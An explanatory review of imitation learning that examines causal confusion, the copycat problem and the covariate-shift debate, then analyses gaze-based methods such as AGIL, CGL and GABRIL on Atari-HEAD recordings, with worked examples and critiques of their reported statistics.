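# Human gaze, attention annotations and language explanations as extra signals in imitation learning

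## Why demonstrations do not show which features matter

Imitation learning trains robots and other programs by example. A person, or sometimes another program, performs a task while a computer records a demonstration, which is a series of observations, such as camera images, each paired with the action the demonstrator took at that moment. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavior cloning (BC), which trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action from each observation. Engineers call the resulting rule for turning observations into actions a policy. Behavior cloning dates from the 1960s and remains common in robotics and self-driving research.

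A demonstration does not record which part of the scene the demonstrator based their actions on. Researchers have tried to supply this information with a second signal from people: where they looked, regions they marked, reasons they gave, or answers to questions about what matters. How much such a signal can help depends on what goes wrong without it.

### The brake light and the number on the screen

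*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the view from the driver's seat, but the dashboard is blacked out for model B and visible to model A. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only model B drives properly on the road. Model A fails because it has learned to brake when a dashboard light is on, and that light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts braking very well in the recordings because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later.

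Causal confusion means relying in this way on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's actions but did not cause them. Much of the literature calls the misleading cue a confounder. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two things, and part of the dispute described below is about that difference.) The usual check in machine learning, predicting actions in demonstrations held back from training, does not catch the fault, because the light and the brake go together there too. The fault appears only when the policy drives and its own actions control the light. The light then stays off until the car brakes, so a policy that relies on it has no cue to start braking.

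To test this idea, de Haan and colleagues added such a cue to five tasks. In three Atari video games, Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, they drew the previous action on the screen as a small number. In two simulated control tasks, MountainCar and the one-legged robot Hopper, they added the previous action to the numbers the policy receives, and for comparison trained a second policy with random noise in its place. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people. Every policy reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the cue approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same level or never reached it. In Pong, the policy trained with the cue predicted held-out actions better than the one trained without it, but played worse.

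Less artificial settings also provide evidence. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from a driving study in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where one policy received the car's past positions and another did not. The policy with the history had lower prediction error (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989) but roughly twice the collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the spread on those counts is wide. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that the score display in ordinary Pong was a confounder. A policy cloned from ordinary screens did badly when they masked the score, while a policy cloned from masked screens played well with or without it. They also extended the previous-action overlay to 27 Atari games. On Pong with the overlay, held-out accuracy did not track the game score, so accuracy cannot be used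 to pick the good policy out of a batch.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy as well. Suppose the observation splits into *n* separate variables. Each one either causes the expert's action or does not, which gives 2ⁿ hypotheses. They train a single network to cover all of them: at each training step the procedure picks a random subset of variables, blanks out the rest, and tells the network which subset it has. The result is a family of candidate policies, one per hypothesis. The next step is to choose among them, and there are two ways of doing it:

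- Ask the expert. Find the situations in which the candidates disagree most, and have the expert supply the right action there.
- Run the candidates. Let them act, record the total reward of each attempt, and use a regression to estimate which variables help.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running candidate policies found the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking the expert also worked, and took far fewer queries than DAgger, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. To get comparable rewards, DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

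Both methods have fairly severe limits. Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. Running candidate policies did, but it requires a measurable reward and a setting where bad policies can act safely, which rules out public roads. The variables must also be cleanly separated. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three input numbers by a fixed rotation, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For images, another network must first separate the variables. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither expert queries nor a reward. It deliberately varies how each demonstration starts and tests which observed features and actions depend on the starting state. This method also assumes separated variables, and the experiments cover two small control systems.

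### A cup, a bowl and one unknown weight

The difficulty can also arise without a light that responds to the driver. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez et al., 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to fetch a coffee cup from a counter where a bowl always stands next to the cup. The arm could learn to go to the cup or to the spot beside the bowl.

A version with numbers makes the problem exact. Measure how far each object has moved from its usual place, in centimeters along the counter. In every demonstration the teacher shifts cup and bowl together, so the two numbers are equal, and then guides the arm to the cup. Now consider all policies of the form

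target = *w* × cup + (1 − *w*) × bowl

When cup and bowl both equal *x*, the target is *wx* + (1 − *w*)*x* = *x*, whatever *w* is. Every one of these policies fits the demonstrations perfectly. At test time someone has moved the bowl, and the cup is at 30 and the bowl at 50:

| *w* | Demonstration, both at 10 | Demonstration, both at 20 | Test, cup at 30, bowl at 50 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
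| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 cm |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 cm |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 cm |

The middle row is a likely outcome. When many solutions fit equally well, ordinary least squares conventionally returns the one with the smallest weights, which here puts half the weight on the cup and half on the bowl, so the arm closes on the empty counter between them.

However many demonstrations of the same kind we add, each contributes only the equation *x* = *x*. Dai and colleagues prove the general linear case: if the inputs are perfectly correlated, one can add any combination that cancels out on the training data to the true weights, and the fit stays perfect "regardless of how many demonstrations the human provides". A demonstration with the cup at 10 and the bowl at 25 would help, because only *w* = 1 sends the arm to 10. But the teacher would have to know that the bowl was causing the ambiguity,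 and many other objects on a kitchen counter could cause it too.

A single fact from the teacher has the same effect. If the teacher says that only the cup matters, the bowl's weight is zero, so *w* = 1, and the demonstrations already collected are enough. A useful signal must rule out the bowl as well as identify the cup, because "the cup matters", taken literally, rules out only *w* = 0 and still allows the arm to go to 40.

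### Where, which attribute, and why

The signals differ in which features they can rule out. A gaze recording shows where a person looked, and a marked region shows where a person thinks the relevant thing is. Either would be enough to distinguish the cup from the bowl, or the pedestrian from the dashboard light, because the objects in each pair occupy different parts of the image.

Knowing where a person looked is not enough when two candidate features are in the same place. On an upright traffic light the red lamp is the top one, so in every demonstration "stop when red" and "stop when the top lamp is lit" give the same action. This is the same problem as in the cup-and-bowl equation, with color and position as the two inputs. A gaze map (an image-sized grid of weights, highest where the person looked) covers both features at once, and a policy that has learned to rely on position will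 fail at a light mounted sideways. An explanation such as "I stopped because the light was red" can separate the two features because it names the attribute. It also connects that attribute to the action, which gives some information about why the driver stopped as well as what the driver was looking at. Dai and colleagues use physical markers to convey the positions of objects, and spoken instructions to draw attention to things such as an indicator light whose color matters. They also note that people cannot easily put some parts of a task into words, such as subconscious visual cues.

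A feature query, which asks a person whether or how a named feature matters, is narrower. The answer to "Does the bowl's position matter?" is clear and fixes *w* at once. But the query tests only the feature it names, so a person or procedure must first identify the bowl's position as a candidate. The expert queries used by de Haan and colleagues instead ask what the expert would do and leave the learner to infer why.

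### Telling less confusion from better play

Most studies in this area report that a method scored higher than behavior cloning. That alone does not show that the method reduced causal confusion, because the extra signal may simply have helped the network to recognize small objects or to learn from less data. A more specific measure is the drop under confounding, the fraction of its own score that a method loses when experimenters add a misleading cue:

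drop = (score without the cue − score with the cue) ÷ score without the cue

*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on 15 Atari games with and without an overlay showing the previous action. Adding the overlay lowers plain behavior cloning's score by about 1% in Freeway, 64% in DemonAttack, and about a quarter in the median game. In DemonAttack with the overlay, the gaze-trained policy scores 66% more than plain cloning. But its own score drops by 61%, nearly as much as plain cloning's, so almost all of its advantage in that game was already present without the overlay.

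The drop in score means little without the score itself, because a policy that always outputs the same action has a drop of zero but is useless. Expressing the drop as a percentage also requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Pong scores can be negative, and a percentage loss from a score near zero is uninformative. The drop also measures resistance only to the cue that the experimenters chose, which may not be the one that misleads a policy in use.

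### The copycat problem

A policy can predict an expert's actions accurately just by repeating the previous one. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The driver brakes for several steps and then uses the throttle, so a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the step where the driver moves off. In a recording of 100 steps, that policy would be about 99% accurate, but if it drove the car it would never move off. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can recover the last action from what it observes. Two successive camera frames are often enough for that.

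Wen and colleagues' evidence comes from six simulated robots. For each, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once on the expert's behavior and once on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were more predictable in all six cases; for Hopper, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's. More predictable clones tended to earn less reward. One simulated walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some copies of a running robot never started to run. Wen and colleagues also point out that all of de Haan's experiments are copycat cases, because the planted cue is always the previous action.

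In the overlay test, human signals can help because the previous action appears in its own patch of the screen, where a person has no reason to look. A method that steers the network toward looked-at regions can therefore exclude that patch. When the policy instead works out its last action from the difference between two frames, there is no separate patch to exclude. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design their gaze method for that case.

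The problem persists in recent robotics work. *BPP* (2026), a study of robot policies with long memories, reports that adding past observations often hurts performance, and that long histories contain irrelevant patterns besides past actions that a policy can fit. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), on fast drone flight, the policy copied its last velocity command. When the command was withheld, the policy relied on the measured velocity as a shortcut instead, which carries much the same information.

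### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis and attribute these failures to covariate shift, a difference between the situations a policy meets in use and those it trained on. In imitation learning, the policy causes this shift itself, because a small mistake leads to a situation the expert rarely visited, where further mistakes are more likely. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 if errors did not make further errors more likely. When they do, the worst-case bound is 10.

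They object to de Haan and colleagues partly over the definition of a confounder. Strictly, a confounder distorts an association because the learner cannot observe it, but in de Haan's tests the learner observes everything, including the previous action. Behavior cloning will then find the right policy if it has unlimited data covering every combination of circumstances and a network able to represent the expert's rule, so any failure must come from limited data or an inadequate model. They report that they reran experiments in which others, including de Haan, had found cloning weak, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different models. Cloning came close to the expert on most of the tasks they tabulate (3,258 against 3,554 on Hopper, for instance), but these are standard tasks without a planted cue, so the scores alone do not settle what happens when there is one. They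 also grant that when a confounder really is hidden, the causal account is correct and more data will not help.

The condition that demonstrations cover every combination matters a great deal. The cup and bowl example violates it because the demonstrations never show the two displacements differing, so no amount of such data recovers *w*. Spencer's description fits better if the displacements differ at random by about a millimeter and the teacher's hand is off by about a centimeter. The demonstrations then contain information about *w*, but the standard error of the estimate is 10/√*N* for *N* demonstrations, so getting it down to 0.1 takes 10,000 demonstrations, which the teacher's remark about the cup can replace. Whether to call this a causal problem or a shortage of data seems largely a matter of taste.

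Later work has mostly distinguished between cases instead of taking a side. Pfrommer and colleagues separate nuisance variables, which the learner can see and should ignore, from confounders that only the expert perceives, such as a horn that the driver hears but the camera does not record. They class the brake light as a nuisance variable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the same light using a hidden common cause, a hazard on the road that makes the driver brake, which turns the light on.

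Guo, Dong and colleagues review the disagreement in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) and conclude that, under either name, this family of failures is "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They study a large robot policy that stays fixed while a small network learns corrections to add to its actions, using the moments when a human operator takes over. The small network is trained to output the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If it also receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and Guo and colleagues prove that its task then becomes identical to cloning the operator from scratch. In a simulated pad-placing task, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding corrections raised the success rate to 95.0% when the small network did not receive the large policy's action, and lowered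 it to 40.0% when it did.

The paper's proof implies that cloning from scratch would work given enough takeovers and a big enough network. Cloning fails here because a small network has only a handful of takeovers to learn from, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues said in 2021. The proof therefore supports the causal side less than the paper's description of this shortcut as one that no amount of data removes would suggest.

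## Gaze in Atari games: as an input and as a training loss

People usually look at what they are acting on, so an eye tracker can collect a second signal during a demonstration without giving the person extra work. Much of the early research on this used Atari games, and several methods use the same public set of recordings, *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019).

### The recordings

Four amateur players spent a total of 117 hours playing 20 Atari games they knew, while an EyeLink 1000 eye tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times a second. The dataset holds about 7.9 million actions and 329 million usable gaze samples. By the end of a session, the tracker's average error was 0.40 visual degrees, or about half a centimeter on a screen 65 cm wide. Tracking needs to be this precise because many important objects in Atari games are tiny.

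The games normally run at 60 frames a second, but here the game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at 20 frames a second if the player held a key down. One reason was that people need 250 to 300 milliseconds to respond, so a recording made at full speed pairs each action with a screen that appeared well after the one that prompted it. In a Breakout example from Zhang and colleagues, the player moves the paddle left 17 frames too late and loses a life, and the resulting training example pairs "left" with the wrong frame.

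Slow play also gives the eyes time to reach everything relevant. In Freeway at full speed, a player watching a red car failed to look at a pink one, which hit the player's chicken 205 milliseconds later. With pauses, a player needed one glance and 217 milliseconds for a simple screen in Frostbite, and a series of eye movements and 1,158 milliseconds for a complicated one. The totals average about 19 actions per second, so if the 117 hours include the pauses, the players must have held a key down most of the time and stopped only at difficult moments. Under these conditions, they matched or beat world records in eight games. Drivers and robot operators cannot pause between decisions, so their gaze is likely to cover less of what matters.

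To make a gaze map, the researchers place a blurred spot at each gaze point and add the spots up. The weight at a location *x* is proportional to

Σₖ exp(−‖*x* − *g*ₖ‖² / 2σ²)

where the *g*ₖ are the gaze points for that frame and σ is one visual degree, about 1.4 cm on this screen. A single spot falls to 61% of its peak one degree away and to 14% two degrees away. The learning programs shrink the screen to 84 × 84 pixels, where one degree covers only about two pixels across and three down.

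Some methods need a network that predicts gaze, because no person is watching the screen when the trained program plays. Zhang and colleagues trained one network per game, which takes the last four frames and outputs a gaze map. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher weight to a random pixel the player looked at than to a random pixel the player did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The networks averaged 0.971 and stayed above 0.94 in every game. A classic model that predicts gaze from contrast, color and edges averaged 0.50, so players evidently looked at what the game required rather than at whatever stood out.

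AUC somewhat overstates the predictor's accuracy, since most of the screen is easy to rule out at any given moment. The correlation between predicted and actual gaze maps ranges from 0.45 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.70 in Enduro. In earlier tests on eight games, *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) found that the correlation averaged 0.478 for the player whose data trained the network and 0.387 for other players. Still, one 15-minute session of training data was enough for an AUC above 0.94 in seven of the eight games.

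### AGIL: gaze as a second input

AGIL stands for Attention Guided Imitation Learning. It works as follows:

1. Train the gaze network on the recorded eye movements.
2. For each frame, predict a gaze map and multiply the image by it, pixel by pixel. The image stays bright where a person would probably look and goes dark elsewhere.
3. Feed the original image into one stack of three convolutional layers and the masked image into another.
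4. Average the two outputs and predict which of 18 joystick actions the player took.

AGIL keeps the original image as an input because a person may act on something remembered from an earlier glance, which the mask would hide. It needs no eye tracker when it plays, but it has to run the gaze network on every frame. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) still uses AGIL as a baseline and lists running the gaze network as one of AGIL's requirements.

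Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit of gaze with a scene from Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. Two identical enemies are on the screen, one to the left and one above. Moving left or up could be right, and only the player's gaze shows which enemy the player is after. Gaze here adds information about the player's current goal that the image alone does not contain, which is a different benefit from removing a misleading cue. With AGIL, accuracy at predicting the player's action in Seaquest rose from 46.0% to 61.6%, and the average game score rose from 252 to 789.

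On the full dataset, AGIL scored higher than behavior cloning in 19 of 20 games, with an average gain of 115%. Breakout accounts for nearly half of that average. Behavior cloning scored 1.3 in that game and AGIL scored 16.1, a gain of 1,138%, although the human players averaged 440. Without Breakout, the average gain is 61%. The median over all 20 games is 52%.

A few games often dominate an average of percentage gains, because a gain has no upper limit, a loss cannot exceed 100%, and a baseline near zero turns a few points into an enormous percentage. If a method doubles the score in one game, from 10 to 20, and halves it in another, from 20 to 10, the average gain is +25%, though the total score is unchanged. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software that runs these games, describes a method that looked far better than its rivals entirely because of one game,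 Zaxxon. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, write that the mean is "often dominated by performance on outlier tasks". They recommend averaging only the middle half of the results instead of using the median, which resists outliers but varies a lot from one set of training runs to the next.

### The same network without gaze

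AGIL adds both gaze and a second stack of layers to plain cloning. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) separated their effects by retraining AGIL's network with the ordinary image in both channels. With all 300 minutes of data per game, this version beat plain cloning by 28.4% on average, while AGIL beat it by 52.3%. So the extra layers alone gave more than half of AGIL's average gain. With only 15 minutes of data, the gains over plain cloning were 1.0% without gaze and 10.1% with it.

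AGIL's average gain is higher than the plain-image version's because of large gains in a few games, such as Venture, Alien and Demon Attack. With 300 minutes of data, AGIL beat the plain-image version in nine games, lost to it in ten and tied in one. Its median gain over cloning was 9%, compared with 14% for the plain-image version.

The control also leaves AGIL with one advantage over plain cloning. The action network receives a single frame, which cannot show which way a ball is moving, but AGIL's gaze network receives four, so the predicted gaze map can carry information about motion. This may partly explain the jump in Breakout, where the right action depends on the ball's direction. A fairer baseline would give the action network all four frames.

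### Learning when to use gaze

Gaze is more informative at some moments than at others. The eyes take in almost nothing while jumping between two points, and a person can rest their eyes on an object without attending to it. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) adds a gate that outputs 1 or 0 for each frame and multiplies the predicted gaze map by that output. When the gate outputs 0, the action network uses only the image. The gate learns from errors in predicting the player's actions.

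Across six games, the gate let gaze through in between 7% of frames (Seaquest) and 37% (Centipede). In a sequence from Breakout, it opened when the ball was coming back toward the paddle and closed when the ball was moving away and the player's actions could not matter. The gated network scored 608 to AGIL's 410 in Asterix and 305 to 233 in Seaquest. It also beat AGIL in Ms. Pac-Man and Phoenix, and matched it in Breakout. A gate that opened at random did worse than the learned gate in all six games, so choosing when to use gaze seems to help.

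Two details weaken the comparison. Thammineni and colleagues report a significant difference from AGIL in Centipede (*p* < 0.01), but their means and standard deviations, 13,023 ± 4,333 and 12,099 ± 4,512 over 30 games each, give a *t* value of only about 0.8. Their plain cloning also scored unusually low, with 528 points in Centipede compared with the 6,169 obtained by the dataset's creators. The gated network predicted the players' actions less accurately than AGIL in four of the six games despite scoring higher, which is one more sign that accuracy on recordings is a poor predictor of game scores.

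### Attending without looking

All of these methods use gaze as a proxy for attention, but people can attend to something without looking at it. A driver can look at the car ahead and still keep track of a cyclist at the edge of view. Psychologists call this covert attention, as opposed to overt attention, which moves with the eyes.

Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) tracked these hidden shifts of attention in *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*. Participants kept their eyes on the center of a screen while attending to a cued location off to the side. The researchers then flashed a spot on the screen and measured the pupil, which shrinks more when the flash falls where the person is attending. Attention traveled more than 10 degrees in roughly 280 milliseconds while the eyes drifted by less than 0.3 degrees, so a gaze map would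 show a steady stare at the center.

Saran and colleagues treat gaze as sufficient but not necessary evidence that something matters, so an imitation learner can't assume that the parts of the screen a person didn't look at are irrelevant. They also found that a strong reinforcement-learning agent playing Breakout relied on more of the screen than people look at.

Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, tried to measure how much the image outside a player's gaze contributes to the player's decisions. They trained networks on the Atari-HEAD recordings to predict the player's action, with and without the surroundings, meaning the part of the image more than about 6 degrees from the gaze point. They measured accuracy as the improvement over always choosing the most common action. Removing the surroundings reduced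 this improvement by a median of 35% to 44%, depending on which other inputs the network had. Removing the gaze maps reduced it by only 2% to 3%, and in five of the 20 games the full network did better without them. In one Space Invaders scene, the player looks at the aliens while the player's ship sits under a shield. The networks without the surroundings predict that the player will fire, but the player first moves out from under the shield.

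The 35% to 44% reflects more than covert attention. As Krauss and Yairi acknowledge, the blanked-out area also contains things the player looked at a second earlier and remembered. A network may also find cues there that predict the action without influencing it, and the study's tests on held-out stretches of the same recordings would not reveal them. Still, the shielded ship is plainly relevant even though the player is not looking at it. A method that discards everything away from the gaze will discard relevant objects like it along with any misleading cues.

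### CGL: gaze as a training loss

Saran and colleagues designed their coverage-based gaze loss (CGL) with this in mind. The network receives only the ordinary image. During training, an extra term in the loss pushes the network's internal activity toward the places where people look. After training the extra term goes away, and the program plays with neither an eye tracker nor a gaze predictor. (The gaze maps used in training do come from a prediction network, which the researchers chose so that all the methods they compared would have the same maps.)

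A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, each showing how strongly one learned feature responds at each place. CGL combines the last such stack into a single grid *f* and converts it into shares that add up to 1:

*f′*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ)

The gaze map *g* also adds up to 1. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how badly one distribution covers another:

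CGL(*g*, *f′*) = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ log[(*g*ᵢ + ε) / (*f′*ᵢ + ε)]

The number ε, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, only prevents division by zero. Training minimizes (1 − α) times the usual action-prediction loss plus α times CGL.

Take an image with just four cells, and suppose the player's gaze is (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0). One network spreads its attention as (0.4, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25) and another as (0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.45). Their losses are

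- 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.1) = 0.69
- 0.8 × log(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.05) = 2.50

The last two cells drop out of both sums because *g* is zero there. This is why the paper describes the loss as having "no penalty for activations where the demonstrator did not pay attention".

That description is mistaken because the attention shares must add up to 1. The first network puts half of its attention on cells where nobody looked, which leaves only half for the cells where people did look. That shortfall accounts for its entire loss of log 2 = 0.69. The second network puts 90% of its attention on cells where nobody looked, which accounts for log 10 = 2.30 of its 2.50 loss. The other 0.19 comes from dividing the remaining attention equally between the first two cells instead of four to one.

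Ignoring ε, the slope of the loss with respect to the activity *f*ᵢ in a cell is *f′*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ. For the first network the slopes are (−0.4, −0.1, +0.25, +0.25), so each training step raises activity in the first two cells and lowers it in the last two. The loss reaches zero only when attention is distributed in exactly the same proportions as gaze, although the paper presents CGL as a less strict alternative to requiring such a match. The loss doesn't depend on how attention is distributed among the cells without gaze, so attention of (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0) also gives 0.69.

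The hidden penalty on features outside the gaze helps with causal confusion. A loss that only encouraged attention to the ball would let the network keep using a misleading number in the corner. The penalty is a drawback for covert attention, where the player attends to something without looking at it, because it applies to the shielded ship as well as the misleading number. The action-prediction loss counteracts the penalty wherever a feature helps predict the action, but it does this for both the ship and the number. The penalty is also incomplete, because CGL acts on the combined grid and features that cancel out in the combination can survive.

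### What CGL gained

With 15 minutes of demonstrations, adding CGL to behavior cloning raised the score in 19 of 20 games, by an average of 95.1%. With 300 minutes it raised the score in all 20, by 86.2%. Montezuma's Revenge alone, where the score went from 100 to 1,200, accounts for more than half of the 15-minute average, which falls to 42% without it. The medians, computed from the scores that Saran and colleagues list for each game, are lower than the averages but still clearly favor CGL:

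| Gain over plain cloning | 15 min, mean | 15 min, median | 300 min, mean | 300 min, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second channel, plain image | 1% | 0% | 28% | 14% |
| AGIL | 10% | 8% | 52% | 9% |
| CGL | 95% | 47% | 86% | 57% |

There are still reasons for caution. The researchers tried seven values of α for CGL, a setting plain cloning lacks, so CGL had more chances to do well if they chose α by game score. The reported spreads cover 30 games played by a trained policy and do not show how much the result would change if the network were retrained. Banayeeanzade and colleagues later found mean gains of only 3.5% for AGIL and 1.4% for CGL on new recordings.

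Saran and colleagues also added CGL to behavioral cloning from observation (BCO) and T-REX. BCO learns from the game screens without a record of the player's actions. It first tries actions in the game to learn which action leads from one screen to the next, then uses this to infer the player's actions and imitate them. CGL improved BCO by 160.9% with 15 minutes of data and 343.6% with 300 minutes. T-REX uses demonstrations ranked from worst to best to learn a reward function, which scores states of the game, and then trains an agent by reinforcement learning to maximize it. CGL improved T-REX by an average of 390.4% with 30 minutes of data and 373.6% with 300 minutes.

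The T-REX results show most clearly how one game can distort an average gain. The largest gain with 30 minutes of data, 3,567%, is in Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 point to 37. The human players averaged about 31,700. Without Frostbite, the average gain falls to 177%, and the median is 71%. Other T-REX gains were large in absolute terms. With 300 minutes of data, the Breakout score rose from 53 to 438, about the human average. The calculation also leaves out games in which the baseline scored zero and CGL did not, which understates CGL's gains.

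### Gaze against simple motion

Players often look at things that move, and a program can find those without an eye tracker. To test whether gaze adds anything beyond motion, Saran and colleagues repeated the BCO experiment with a motion map in place of the gaze map, made by subtracting the first of the four input frames from the last. With 15 minutes of data, the motion map improved BCO by 134.3% and the gaze map by 160.9%. With 300 minutes, the improvements were 212.9% and 343.6%. They conclude that gaze carries information beyond motion.

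The evidence for this is weak. Most of gaze's lead with 300 minutes of data comes from Centipede, where gaze gained 4,460% and motion 1,894%. Without that game, motion gained slightly more, about 108% compared with 101% for gaze. In ten of the 20 games the two versions have the same average score, in some cases zero. In Name This Game both scored 2,770 in all 30 test games, which suggests the policies were repeating a fixed pattern of actions whatever was on the screen. BCO seems to have been too weak a learner to show a difference between the two maps. The same control on ordinary behavior cloning, which worked much better, would have been more informative.

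### The overlay test

Saran and colleagues then printed the previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done, and retrained both methods on 15 minutes of data. Plain cloning lost 47.8% of its score on average and CGL lost 34.0%, which suggests that CGL reduces causal confusion as well as improving play.

The difference varies across games. In Hero, plain cloning lost 99% of its score and CGL lost 47%, and in Berzerk the losses were 69% and 12%. But CGL lost a larger share of its score than plain cloning in eight of the 20 games, and in Montezuma's Revenge both scores fell to zero. CGL's average also benefits from an odd result in Enduro, where its score doubled from 4.2 to 8.3 when the researchers added the overlay, though people averaged 336. Without Enduro, the average losses are 47% for cloning and 41% for CGL. The median losses are further apart, at 57% and 23%, but the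 median game-by-game difference is only about 3 percentage points.

The paper also reports that with the overlay present, CGL outscored plain cloning by 571%. Nearly all of that gain comes from Hero, where cloning fell to 110 points while CGL stayed at about 10,000. Without Hero, the gain is 100%, close to the 95% that CGL gained with no overlay.

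## GABRIL: a direct test of gaze against a planted misleading cue

The averages in CGL's overlay test depended largely on a few games, so the test left it unclear how well gaze protects a policy from a misleading cue. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran a larger test with a new method, GABRIL (GAze-Based Regularization in Imitation Learning). Like CGL, GABRIL adds a gaze term to the training loss and needs no gaze data after training. The two methods differ in how they build the gaze map and how they compare it with the network's activity.

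### Gaze from before and after the frame

Players often act on something they saw a moment ago, and they tend to look at an object shortly before it starts to matter. GABRIL's map for frame *i* therefore combines gaze points from the *k* frames before it and the *k* frames after it:

*ḡ*ᵢ = Σⱼ α^|*j*| × *N*(gaze point in frame *i* + *j*, spread γβ^(−|*j*|)), with *j* running from −*k* to *k*

Here *N* is a round Gaussian spot. Because α and β are below 1, gaze points from more distant frames make fainter and wider spots. The last step rescales the map to values from 0 to 1. The map can use gaze points from later frames because training happens after the recording and the finished policy never receives the map.

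For Atari, α is 0.7, β is 0.99 and γ is 15. If a player watches the ball for five frames and the current frame is the middle one, the spots add up to a height of about 1 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.49 = 3.38. A point that the eyes cross for a single frame, three frames away, gets 0.7³ = 0.34, a tenth as much. Jumps between gaze points therefore show up only faintly in the map. Because β is close to 1, the spots widen by only 1% per frame.

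If γ counts pixels of the 84 × 84 image, each spot has a spread of about 15 pixels, or 18% of the screen's width, compared with two or three pixels in the Atari-HEAD maps. A wide spot allows for tracker error and covers some of the player's peripheral vision, but it will also cover a misleading cue nearby. The researchers adjusted the spread by hand. All four later worked on a method that replaces gaze, *AutoFocus-IL*. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) states that gaze needs "very careful tuning" because it usually rests on one point while people also use peripheral vision.

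### Comparing attention with gaze

GABRIL turns the last convolutional layer's activity into an attention map in four steps:

1. Take the absolute value of every activation.
2. Average over all features at each place, which leaves one grid.
3. Apply a softmax, so that the values in the grid add up to 1.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

The training loss is then

*L* = *L*_BC + λ × (mean squared difference between attention map and gaze map)

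where *L*_BC is the usual action-prediction loss and λ is 10 for Atari.

Because GABRIL takes absolute values, two features that respond to the misleading number with +3 and −3 both count as 3. They can cancel out when CGL combines the features into one grid.

Squaring the difference also changes which mistakes cost most. Take an image with four cells and a gaze map of (1, 0.25, 0, 0). One network spreads its misplaced attention, (0.4, 0.1, 0.25, 0.25), and another concentrates it in one cell, (0.4, 0.1, 0.5, 0). Adding up the squared differences gives

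- 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.51 for the first network
- 0.36 + 0.0225 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.63 for the second

CGL gives both networks the same loss. A number in a corner of the screen attracts concentrated attention, so GABRIL's loss should work better than CGL against it. Whether this explains the results is unknown, because nobody has swapped one loss for the other while keeping everything else the same.

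### The proposition and its two premises

Banayeeanzade and colleagues motivate the loss with a short proof. They divide the factors behind an image into causal factors *s*, which a good player needs, and confounders *t*. A policy is robust if changing *t* while holding *s* fixed never changes the distribution of its actions. The policy consists of an encoder ψ, which turns the image *o* into features, and a function *f*, which turns the features into an action. The proof has two premises:

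- Gaze does not depend on the confounders. If someone changes *t* and leaves *s* alone, the distribution of gaze maps *g* stays the same.
- Some invertible function φ turns the features into the gaze map, *g* = φ(ψ(*o*)), so the features can be recovered from gaze alone.

Since ψ(*o*) = φ⁻¹(*g*), the action is *f*(φ⁻¹(*g*)), which depends on the image only through gaze. Changing the confounders does not affect gaze, so it cannot affect the action.

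The researchers concede that the premise about gaze does not always hold, because confounders can distract even an expert. A driver, for example, may well glance at a brake light that comes on in front of them. The premise is more likely to hold in the Atari test than in a car. The paper describes one set of recordings and a number added to the training images, so the players probably never had a chance to look at the number.

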